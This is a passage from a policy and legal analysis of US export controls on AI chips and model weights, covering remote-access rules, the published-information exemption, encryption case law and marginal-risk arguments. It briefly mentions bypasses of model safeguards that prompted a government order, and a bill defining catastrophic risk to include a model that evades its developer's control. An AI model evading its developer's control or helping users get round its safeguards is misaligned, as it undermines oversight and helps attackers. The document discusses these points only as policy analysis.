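The bill also bears on the June order. Representative Mike Lawler, who wrote it, called remote access a "major loophole" that existing controls did not cover, in a debate reproduced in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Remarks by individual members are weak evidence of what a 2018 statute means, and a court could see the bill as a clarification. BIS itself had pressed for the bill, which is stronger evidence. WilmerHale infers in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the bureau thought it needed a change in the statute. As of 18 November the bill had not become law, and it will lapse in January unless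 the Senate acts.

### The November 2026 rule on rented computing power

For several years, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best American chips but appeared free to rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, restricts such rentals by controlling the hardware. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million total processing performance (TPP). These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

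The limit equals about 750 H100s, or slightly less than five racks of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Training the worked model takes about 6.7 million chip-hours, so 750 H100s would need roughly a year. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP would take them more than eight years. The limit therefore allows modest training runs but makes the largest ones impractical at any single site. Separate data centres count together if they share workloads as one system. A company could still rent smaller clusters from unconnected operators, which would suit running a model better than training one.

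The supplier must obtain the data centre's customer checks, including checks on who owns those customers. If the data centre won't provide them, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a violation unless the supplier resolves the doubt first. The rule makes an exception for systems that only recommend products or content, provided someone reports the arrangement to BIS.

Most of the rule is ordinary export control, because the chips move to another country. It is more controversial when it applies to chips that are already abroad. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia has 2,000 H100s and agrees to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese customer. No hardware moves, but BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within Malaysia that needs a licence. WilmerHale notes that BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the EAR, and questions whether BIS has the authority for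 every part of the new rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

The rule does not cover a data centre in Virginia, because chips installed there have not left the United States. A Chinese customer could therefore rent 1,000 H100s there without triggering the new requirement, which is hard to reconcile with the rule's purpose.

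The rule does not treat each prompt to a chatbot as an export, but it does cover indirect access to computing power. WilmerHale reads it as extending to a data centre whose permitted customer trains or provides models for a Chinese company. An American developer that serves a very large Chinese client from chips in Singapore might therefore have to count those chips.

### Speed and predictability

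The June order took effect within hours, three days after the models' release. An ordinary rule would have taken months, and if the bypass was as serious as Sacks believed, attackers could have used it in the meantime. Sending a confidential letter also avoids revealing the flaw to them.

Without a published threshold, Anthropic could not have known before the release what would trigger an order. The House members asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to lift the requirement and whether Commerce had tested all models against the same standard. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. A company that doesn't know which test it failed is in a poor position to refuse the government's terms. Anthropic got the order lifted by negotiating, and its promises extended to models it had not yet released.

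Publishing a threshold need not slow the government down much. A law could say in advance which capabilities, combined with what kind of safeguard failure, justify an immediate suspension, and officials could keep the technical evidence secret. The FRONTIER Act does part of this by defining catastrophic risk and limiting a provisional order to 45 days. Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice", though in practice the order lasted 18 days. The bill does not specify how serious a bypass of the safeguards must be to justify an order. Anthropic and several partners are drafting a scale that scores a bypass on how much ability it unlocks beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A similar scale could fill the gap, but a government should set the cut-off itself, since the companies would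 benefit from a lenient one.

The November rule is more predictable because it specifies a number and a defined group of customers, but it still lets BIS add licence requirements by "is informed" letter. BIS also now interprets a 2023 control to have already covered data centres where a restricted company used more than half the computing power, and it invites companies that violated the control to report themselves. Data centre operators who relied on the earlier advice about cloud services could not have planned for this interpretation.

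### Nationality as a boundary

The deemed export rule suits a workplace because an employer knows its engineers, sees their documents when it hires them, and can keep a few of them away from a particular file. An online service typically knows a user's email address, payment card and rough location. Location is a poor guide to nationality. As Anthropic described the June order, it applied by nationality, so it covered a German in Chicago but not an American in Berlin. Checking the passports of hundreds of millions of users would be slow and intrusive, and a foreign intelligence service could still borrow an American's account.

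Nationality is also a poor predictor of whether a user is dangerous. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal would have kept access to Fable 5 while a Japanese hospital's security team lost it. According to Baran, more than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the ban was hampering legitimate defensive work.

The November rule's test is where the customer and its parent are headquartered. This is more workable because few customers rent hundreds of advanced chips, and those that do sign contracts and can produce ownership records. A tiered law could use the same approach for models above a capability threshold. The developer would verify the identity and purpose of the few customers who want the version with fewer safeguards, wherever they come from, and keep the safeguards on for everyone else. Anthropic was already doing roughly this with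 Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before the order.

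## The exemption for published technology

If Anthropic had posted Fable 5's weights for anyone to download, the June order would probably have had nothing to restrict. The EAR generally don't cover technology or software that is already public, and an "is informed" letter can only restrict items that the EAR cover. Most controls on dangerous buyers and uses would also stop applying, although Americans still may not knowingly support a foreign weapons programme. The essay in the Harvard Law Review calls this exemption a "plausible out" for Anthropic. That seems wrong, because users could send questions to Fable 5 but never received a copy of it.

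### What the rules require

The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* exempts unclassified technology and software once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Libraries, open conferences, subscriptions that anyone can buy and public websites count as ways to publish. Sending a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to a journal's editors also counts if the author intends it to become public on acceptance. Some encryption software and some files for making guns remain controlled even when they are public.

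A separate exemption covers "fundamental research" whose results are not yet public. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines this as research in science, engineering or mathematics of a kind ordinarily published. The researchers must intend to publish the results and not have accepted restrictions for commercial or security reasons. A sponsor may still check a draft for its own confidential information, or delay it briefly to protect a patent. Both companies and universities can use the exemption, but if a company later decides to keep its results private, those results come under the EAR.

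The Wassenaar lists contain general notes with a similar effect, and Annex I of the EU's dual-use regulation repeats them in nearly the same words. The notes exempt technology and software "in the public domain", which means available without restrictions on further dissemination. They also exempt "basic scientific research", meaning work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and not primarily for a practical purpose.

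The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) describes the American definition of "published" as substantially the same as Wassenaar's. The two sets of rules differ more over research.

| | US: fundamental research | Wassenaar and EU: basic scientific research |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | Whether the researchers are free to publish and intend to | Whether the work seeks basic knowledge |
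| Applied research | Can qualify | Generally does not |
| What it exempts | Technology and software | Technology only |

Suppose a new control list entry covered the worked model. An American developer that planned from the start to release the weights could argue that they came from fundamental research, and on that basis let foreign engineers handle them during training. A French developer with the same plan would struggle to call its work basic research, because a chatbot has a practical purpose. It would probably need a licence to send the weights abroad before release.

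### Why export law leaves public information alone

Controlling information that anyone can download achieves very little. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2011) gave this reason when it stopped controlling certain publicly available encryption programs. The rules did not stop people from publishing the programs, after which anyone could download them. The same is largely true of open-weight models once copies have spread. The model in the worked example would still need expensive chips to run, but a foreign government could probably obtain enough of them.

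However, an item can meet the legal definition of "published" before it has spread. One commenter on the 2016 rule called internet posting a "loophole", because the website might be obscure and the rule sets no minimum time for a file to stay online. The worked model's five terabytes of weights would take 11 hours to download at one gigabit per second. A developer could post the weights for an hour, remove them before anyone on such a connection had a full copy, and argue that the weights were exempt. BIS acknowledged the objection but kept the rule.

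Science also depends on researchers being able to share and check results. A 1985 presidential directive, quoted in UIDP's *Contract Accord 7*, made classification the way to control federally funded fundamental research when national security requires it. Unclassified research of this kind stays free of restrictions unless a statute provides otherwise. This gives scientists a clear rule and makes officials decide in advance what is secret.

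For models, this argument supports publishing papers and training methods more strongly than publishing weights. Researchers do need weights to study a model's internal workings. NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, also found in its report on open models that releasing weights lets people with fewer resources take part in AI research. But a scientist can check a result without everyone else having the weights. A developer could give them only to qualified researchers, though somebody would have to decide who qualifies, and a student at a little-known university might not get access.

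The third reason is freedom of speech. The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraints", which require permission before someone speaks. A research paper about a model is clearly speech, but it is much less certain that the weights are. The closest precedents are court cases about encryption.

### Encryption controls and PGP

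Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper might have to try. There are 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys as 40-bit keys, so a computer that could try every 40-bit key in an hour would take about seven and a half years to try every 56-bit key. Key length was an attractive threshold for export rules because it was exact and closely related to how hard a message would be for American intelligence agencies to read.

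The government originally treated nearly all encryption as a munition, and the State Department licensed its export. In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes how the limits loosened:

| Period | What companies could generally export |
|---|---|
| Before the 1996 reform | 40-bit encryption; some stronger products for banks and foreign subsidiaries |
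| From 1996 | 56-bit encryption, if the maker agreed to develop a way to recover keys within two years |
| From 1998 | 56-bit encryption to most countries after one review, without that promise |
| From 2000 | Any key length to most private users, usually after a review |

Free software made these controls harder to enforce even before the government relaxed them. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), which used keys far longer than 40 bits. He gave it to friends, and copies soon appeared on internet sites that foreigners could use. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years for possible illegal export. They closed the case in January 1996 without charges, so no court decided whether he had exported anything.

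PGP also exposed an odd distinction in the rules, which controlled encryption source code on a disk but not in a book. Supporters of PGP later printed the source code of a new version, took the books to Europe and scanned the pages back into a computer. This would not work for the model in the worked example, because its weights would fill 2.5 billion pages at a thousand numbers per page.

### What the courts decided

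Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. The State Department refused permission for both, and he sued. In May 1999 a panel of three federal appeal judges ruled for him by two to one in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, so licensing its publication was a prior restraint. It faulted the licensing system for lacking three safeguards that the Supreme Court requires of prior restraints:

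- a fixed time limit on the restriction;
- prompt review by a judge;
- a duty on the government to go to court and prove its case.

That opinion is not precedent, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it in September 1999 so that a larger group of judges could rehear *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*. Before they ruled, the government changed its regulations, and in February 2000 the Commerce Department reportedly told Bernstein that he could post his source code.

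Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law, won a lasting ruling in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The court sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new export regulations, without striking down the export rules. It added that national security can sometimes outweigh free speech, but the government would have to show that the harm was real and that the restriction would reduce it "in a direct and material way".

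In a third case, Philip Karn challenged a decision that let him export a book of encryption code but not a disk containing the same code. According to the Congressional Research Service, a federal trial court in Washington upheld the decision because the government had restricted the disk for what it could do, not for any ideas in it. The court declined to consider whether foreigners could already get the same algorithms, calling that a question of foreign policy.

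The cases established that source code can be protected speech, but no appeal court ruling that still stands held the encryption controls unconstitutional. The Bernstein panel also declined to rule on object code. EFF, the digital rights group that represented Bernstein, still summarises the principle as "code is speech", which is broader than what the courts held, and argues that restrictions on AI models raise the same concerns.

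### The 2000 rule and what remains of it

*Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), a rule issued by BIS's predecessor, the Bureau of Export Administration, largely ended the dispute over open-source encryption. It let programmers post encryption source code online without review, so long as nobody had to pay a fee or royalty for products made with it. The programmer only had to email the bureau the web address or a copy of the code by the time of posting. People who used the code later did not have to notify anyone. Under the rule, posting the code did not by itself establish that the programmer knew of an illegal export, even though anyone could download it.

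Very little of this control remains. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 742.15 Encryption items*, public encryption source code is outside the EAR, even if commercial users must pay royalties. Its author must still notify the government if it uses "non-standard cryptography", broadly meaning methods that no recognised standards body has adopted and that are not otherwise published. Private encryption products remain on the control list, but most qualify for a licence exception. The regulation still states that the government controls encryption software because of its function, not because of any information it conveys.

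The 2000 rule shows that a government can give up licensing and still receive a record of what people publish. It worked partly because the government had stopped trying to prevent the spread of strong encryption. A notice sent at release is much less useful if officials want to test a model before it is released.

### Whether weights resemble source code

*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that model weights generally don't qualify as protected speech. Programmers read source code to understand one another's ideas, but even an expert can't tell what billions of weights mean by looking at them. A computer mainly uses weights to turn an input into an output, so they are closer to object code. Rozenshtein also rejects the idea that an object is speech merely because people can learn from it, since a padlock isn't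 speech even though people can learn how it works by taking it apart.

The strongest reply is that weights are a kind of scientific data. Nobody learns much by reading raw earthquake measurements either, yet publishing them is part of science, and researchers analyse weights with software to find out how models work. Rozenshtein accepts that scientific data may be protected but answers that people mostly use weights to run models. That answer seems right for an ordinary commercial release. It is less convincing for a small model that a university publishes alongside a paper so that others can check claims about the model's internal structure.

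Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. First, a ban on weights might violate users' rights if it prevented them from using a model at all, just as a ban on a video game could violate players' rights even if the game's object code is not speech. He thinks this would rarely matter, since most people use closed models or reach models through the cloud. But that answer depends on some company offering the model online, and it doesn't help a person who wants to ask questions without a company keeping a record. Second, the First Amendment would apply to someone who posts weights as a protest, such as against AI regulation. The government could still win if it had an important reason unrelated to suppressing the message and restricted no more speech than necessary.

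Digital rights groups are more doubtful about controls. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) told NTIA that the government may need to tailor its policies on open models to satisfy the First Amendment.

The latest appeals court ruling favours Rozenshtein's approach. New Jersey prohibits giving unlicensed residents the digital instructions for 3D-printing a gun. In February 2026, the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of a challenge to that law in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). *Is Code Protected Speech?* describes the court's new five-factor test for deciding whether the First Amendment covers a piece of code. According to The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*, a challenger must give facts showing that the code communicates ideas and is not just a functional tool, and Defense Distributed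 had not given enough detail. The court refused to rehear the case in April, according to Knapp's *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions* (2026), and the company has taken the case to the Supreme Court.

The ruling concerns gun files and binds only the federal courts in one region. If other courts adopt it, a developer challenging a control on weights would need evidence that people study its weights, and download counts alone would not be enough.

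### The first publication problem

The exemption applies to information that is already public, but information is not yet public when someone first releases it. If posting the example model counted as an ordinary export, its developer would need any licence required for that export, while anyone who shared the model a day later would not.

American regulators have mostly avoided this problem by exempting the act of publishing too. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) included guidance that a researcher could send a paper to a foreign journal without a licence, because the EAR did not cover technology that the transaction itself would make public. In 2016 a commenter pointed out that publishing a controlled item would release it from control under the new definition, and BIS confirmed that published items were outside the EAR.

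This weakens the argument that control would be futile. The rationale for the 2011 encryption rule was that controlling the software was pointless because it was public, but people could publish it partly because no rule stopped them. A licensing officer would have a real chance of limiting the spread of the model in the worked example before release, when it might exist in a few copies on one company's servers, but almost no chance afterwards. The exemption removes control at the only point when it could do much good, though how much good also depends on whether similar models are already available.

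Publishing can nevertheless be a controlled export if a rule makes it one. Before the 2000 reform, posting encryption software online counted as an export unless the author took steps to block foreign access. In 2015 the State Department proposed that military technical data released without authorisation should not count as public. After heavy criticism, the department left the change out of its 2016 rules.

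The gun-file rule is the clearest current example. Under section 734.7, a file posted online remains subject to the EAR if it is ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool and would produce a listed firearm or its frame or receiver. An article about the gun's design can still be exempt, so the rule restricts files with a narrow function and leaves most discussion unrestricted. The rule still applies after a file has spread, so a person who reposts one from a foreign website may need a licence. Prosecutors can charge people who repost without a required licence, but this does little to keep the design from foreign buyers.

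BIS could write a rule similar to the one for gun files, covering weights that are ready to run and exceed a capability threshold. The rule would suit models less well, because a model that helps attackers break into networks also translates letters and writes software, so refusing a license would block a great deal of harmless use. The government would also need a better reason for control than it had with encryption, which protected banks and businesses as well as hostile governments. Tests showing that a model gives serious help with weapons could provide one.

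A narrower option is to control only the first release. The developer would notify the government perhaps 30 days beforehand, officials would test the model, and the developer could publish unless the government obtained a court order. Later copies would be exempt, as they were under the 2000 encryption rule. China's draft automatic licence would also require a filing before a first open release, but it does not guarantee a testing period.

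This design would have a better chance of surviving a free-speech challenge than an ordinary export licence, because it has a deadline and the government must persuade a judge. By contrast, the limits on judicial review of BIS decisions are close to what the Bernstein panel objected to. Under Anthropic's draft bill, Commerce would have to go to a judge first, so the bill fits the panel's safeguards better than the FRONTIER Act does.

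### Conditions, leaks and approved researchers

Developers often release weights under licences that forbid certain uses, such as building weapons. These weights should still count as published if anyone may download and share them, because section 734.7 refers to restrictions on dissemination, not on use. BIS treats copyright in the same way. The weights would probably not count as published if the licence forbade users to pass on copies, or if the developer refused applicants from some countries. A sign-up form shouldn't matter if everyone who completes it gets the weights, but if staff turn some people away, the weights are not really available to the public.

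The exemption is harder to apply to stolen weights. In 2016 a commenter on a BIS rule noted that the definition of "published" did not address information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. BIS agreed and left such cases to other laws. The definition, read literally, requires only that the item be available, so weights that a thief posted on a public website would probably no longer be subject to the EAR. The thief could still be liable for sending them abroad before they were public, if that export needed a licence. Under the same rule, a hacker who uses a stolen password to obtain technology is responsible for its release, rather than the unwitting victim.

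Without an exemption for leaked weights, a security researcher in Boston could commit an export offence by sharing a leaked model with a colleague in Toronto, while millions of people abroad downloaded the same file. The exemption seems to reward theft, but trade secret and copyright law can still give the owner a claim against people who copy the model. Because controls on later copies would protect very little, a sensible rule would punish the thief severely and require strong security from the developer.

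Weights that a developer gives only to approved researchers do not count as published. In February 2023 Meta released its first Llama model in this way, and within about two weeks someone had posted the weights online. If an export control entry had covered the weights, Meta might have needed licences for the foreign researchers it approved, but not for a release to everyone. The exemption also covers material sent to people conducting fundamental research, if the sender intends it to become public once accepted for publication. A developer that plans to keep the weights restricted indefinitely can't rely on this provision.

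The exemption therefore gives developers a reason to choose the riskier release. A company could need a licence for every foreign recipient if it gave the model in the worked example to 200 researchers whose identities it had checked, but it would need none if it posted the model publicly. BIS could reduce this problem with a licence exception for vetted researchers, on condition that they keep the weights secure and don't pass them on.

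## Whether a control should depend on what is available elsewhere

One reason for exempting published technology from export controls is that restricting something anyone can download achieves little. For the same reason, restricting an unpublished model may achieve little if an adversary can already get an equally capable one elsewhere.

Joseph Hoefer, a government relations strategist, raised this question in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026), three days after the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He distinguishes a capability-based (absolute) rule, under which the government controls a model because it has a dangerous ability, from an incremental-risk (marginal) rule, under which the government controls a model only if it adds materially to what an adversary can already get.

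Suppose a model scores 70 on a test of hacking ability, the threshold for danger is 60, and the best downloadable model scores 68. An absolute rule would cover the model, but a marginal rule probably wouldn't, because the model scores only two points higher than the downloadable one.

Anthropic's defence in June was based on marginal risk. It argued that other public models could find the same software flaws, which would be irrelevant under an absolute rule. Hoefer notes that the government decided privately, so outsiders could not easily tell which rule it was applying.

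### Three versions of the marginal rule

Export control law has long had a rule on foreign availability. Part 768 of the EAR lets the Commerce Department lift a national security control if buyers can get a comparable item from a non-American source in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. The President can keep the control anyway if lifting it would harm national security. In 2015, after a request from the trade association SEMI, the department found that China already had a domestic source of comparable plasma-etching machines, which carve circuits into chips.

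For open-weight models, the best-known version is the marginal risk framework of Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They compare an open model with closed models and with older tools such as web search. The framework has six steps, shown here for the risk that criminals use the worked model to break into small companies' websites:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are.
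2. Estimate the existing risk. The criminals can already use scanning tools and closed models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as firewalls and software updates.
4. Gather evidence of the added risk, for example by comparing people who have the model with people who don't.
5. Consider how easily others can defend against the added risk. The companies could run the same model to find their own flaws first.
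6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues found existing research insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models. NTIA took a similar approach in its 2024 report and recommended monitoring open models instead of restricting them. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) uses a stricter marginal test, which depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome.

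The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk depends partly on what is available elsewhere. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes help that is "not otherwise publicly available" with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. The text from the US House of Representatives refers to "assistance that is not publicly available" and separately excludes information that the public can get in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model".

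The exclusion allows a developer to cite a textbook but not a rival's chatbot. The wording on assistance has no such limit, so a developer could argue that help from a downloadable model is already publicly available. A court might accept this argument because the drafters ruled out foundation models in one provision and not in the other, or reject it because it defeats the purpose of the exclusion. Congress could settle the question with a short amendment.

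The bill's requirement that assistance be unavailable elsewhere applies only to help with weapons. The definition also covers a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evades its developer's control, whether or not other models can do the same.

| Rule | What officials compare the model or item with | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign availability | Comparable items from non-American sources | Can end a control |
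| Marginal risk framework | Closed models and older tools, given existing defences | Informs policy but has no legal force |
| FRONTIER Act, help with weapons | Assistance available to the public | Publicly available help doesn't count as a catastrophic risk |
| FRONTIER Act, information | Public sources other than foundation models | Such information doesn't count either |

ECCN 4E091 also depended partly on what was available elsewhere, since it exempted closed models that took less training than someone would need to match the best published model.

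### The argument for a marginal rule

The argument has four premises:

1. The purpose of the control is to keep an ability from an adversary.
2. An adversary who can't get one model will use the best substitute.
3. If the substitute is about as good, the control does little to limit what the adversary can do.
4. Controls have costs, such as lost sales, slower research and fewer tools for defenders.

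It follows that controlling a model with a readily available equal costs something and achieves little.

The first premise is true of export licences but not of duties to test a model or report incidents, which are useful even if the model adds nothing new.

The second premise is more plausible for an intelligence service than for a casual criminal. Large open-weight models need expensive chips, and someone without technical skills may be unable to set one up or find a company that hosts it.

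Most disputes will be about the third premise, because whether a substitute is "about as good" depends on the task. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to release the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives results from a simulated company network and from tasks based on 41 known flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser.

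| | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 in 10 | Up to 7 in 10 |
| Browser flaws turned into full control of the program | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

An attacker could have used Kimi K3 to break into a small, weakly defended network by trying repeatedly, but it was no substitute if the attacker needed full control of a browser. Four days before the order on Anthropic's models ended, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight progress had made the dispute irrelevant. The Kimi results suggest this was premature, at least for the hardest tasks.

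An open-weight model can in some ways be more useful to an attacker than a stronger closed one, since nobody can monitor its use or enforce its safeguards. It may also be cheaper. A long attack run cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A fair comparison would therefore keep the closed model's safeguards on and account for the chance that attackers get around them.

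Anthropic's argument in June also depended on the other models used for comparison. An equivalent model on a foreign hard drive is beyond the US government's reach. But if the equivalent is another closed American model, the government could restrict it too, so its existence doesn't show that control is futile.

### Objections and replies

A series of small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose officials permit any model that raises an attacker's chance of success by no more than a tenth compared with the best model already available. If the chance starts at 5 per cent, ten releases at that limit bring it to 5 × 1.1^10, or about 13 per cent, although officials judged each release nearly harmless.

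One reply is to measure from a fixed date, such as OpenAI's baseline of 2021. This shows the total increase, but it works much like an absolute rule, because nearly every leading model now exceeds the tools of 2021. That includes models anyone can download, which it would still be futile to deny an adversary. It makes more sense to use both baselines. The fixed one shows how much more defenders have to cope with, and the current one shows whether withholding a particular model would help.

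A marginal rule can also let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone else. Once one company releases a dangerous model, its rivals can say that theirs add no further risk. OpenAI's framework already lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Even without a careless developer, if three American companies have equally capable closed models, each can argue that the other two already offer the same capabilities, and the government ends up restricting none of them.

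Officials can avoid much of this by counting only weights that people have already downloaded and services run by companies outside their jurisdiction, since they cannot withdraw either. The foreign availability rule comes close to this because it requires a non-American source. Read literally, though, that requirement could exclude an American open-weight model even after people abroad had copied it widely. A rule for models should therefore depend on whether officials can still withdraw the model, not on the nationality of its source.

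Under this solution, the first open release of a new ability is still the decisive one. A marginal rule would cover that release, because nothing equivalent is available yet. But if the developer is in another country, only that country's government may be able to stop the release.

Hoefer's strongest argument for an absolute rule is that a government can't "un-export" a capability once it has spread. If officials wait for proof that a model adds something new, they may act too late. AISI makes a similar point about open-weight models, whose release creates a permanent risk of misuse. Wrongly allowing a dangerous model does damage that nobody can undo, unlike the limited damage from delaying a harmless one for two months.

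That is a good reason to make the developer prove that an equivalent exists, and to hold the release while officials check, but not to ignore what they find. The argument is also weaker for closed models, because the developer can withdraw access, as Anthropic did within hours. Some harm would remain, since thieves could have copied the weights or rivals could have trained on the model's answers.

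Hoefer also doubts that agencies have the skill to apply a marginal rule. They would need to know what models around the world can currently do, while under an absolute rule they would only need to test one model. Hoefer expects this difference to push agencies towards absolute rules, whether or not those rules are better.

Agencies have some of the necessary skill. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 within about three weeks of the model's release, and the joint preliminary report on Kimi K3 came out four days before the developer planned to publish the model's weights. However, the published comparisons are much better for hacking than for biology. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results, and CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 measured how readily the model answered sensitive questions, not whether the answers were right. An official deciding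 whether a model added to the risk of a biological attack would have little public evidence to use.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Researchers usually express the gap between open-weight and closed models in months. They take an open-weight model's test score, find the earliest closed model that did at least as well, and count the time between the two releases.

Sebastian Raschka, a machine learning engineer, applies this method to general ability. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, he uses one fixed version of an index from Artificial Analysis, a testing company, because the current version keeps changing. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because Raschka counts up to the present and no better open-weight model had appeared since.

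CAISI uses a statistical method from school testing, called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, then finds the values that best fit the results, using this formula for the chance of success:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converts abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. In May, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point difference makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times better, so on a task GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro would succeed about 7 per cent of the time.

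| Estimate | Open-weight model | Subject | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average since January | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
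| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | About 3 months |

The October figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which scores cyber ability on a separate index. The July figures for general and cyber ability follow from the release dates in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which matched the model with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

How far behind open models appear probably depends as much on the choice of model and tests as on whether the tests measure hacking or general ability. Results from Raschka and Epoch AI suggest that open models are further behind in hacking, but CAISI's two figures for GLM-5.2 suggest the opposite.

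The gap between open and closed models tends to look smaller on tests that developers have already seen. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 sets of tests and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public ones and 8 to 10 months on private ones. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind, while CAISI estimated about eight. On one of CAISI's private tests, which involves rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent, but the two models were within a few points of each other on public mathematics tests.

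Readers may also distrust CAISI's larger estimate, because an American agency has reasons to report an American lead. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and notes that Artificial Analysis found a steady gap while CAISI found a widening one. However, CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, which limits its ability to pick favourable tests.

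All these gaps measure how long open models took to catch up in the past. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, explains that GLM-5.2, with an index score of 51, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model at the time already scored 60. The lag showed how long open models had taken to reach 51, not how long they would take to reach 60. If closed models make a sudden jump, the measured lag can stay small for months before it grows. AISI similarly warns that open models may or may not match the gains of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as quickly as they matched earlier ones.

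### What six months of control would buy

Suppose a closed model becomes able to break into well-defended networks in January, and an open-weight model can do the same in July. Against current defences, attackers with this ability would cause $100 million of damage a month. Six months of repairs would steadily reduce that to $40 million. Suppose also that a control prevents all misuse of the closed model.

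| | January to June | July to December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control; defenders make repairs while under attack | $420 million | $240 million | $660 million |
| Control; defenders start repairs in July | None | $420 million | $420 million |
| Control; defenders start repairs in January | None | $240 million | $240 million |

The control saves $240 million if defenders waste the time and $420 million if they use it. It is worthwhile only if it costs less than it saves, including the lost value of the harmless uses it prevents. A control that also keeps the model from defenders, as the June order did at first, makes the larger saving much harder to achieve.

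Defenders would have to use the closed model to find their own flaws, write fixes and get them installed before July. Early access seems to help them find flaws faster. A post reproduced in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* describes a study of 13 large American companies that received Mythos Preview in April. Compared with Chinese technology companies, which had no access, each disclosed about 36 more flaws a month than expected, on a base of 29. Compared with 26 large companies from outside China, the increase was about 40 per cent. Over six months, that would mean between 900 and 2,800 additional flaws across the 13 companies. Anthropic chose the companies, so they may have been unusually well prepared. Disclosing a flaw also doesn't fix it on users' computers.

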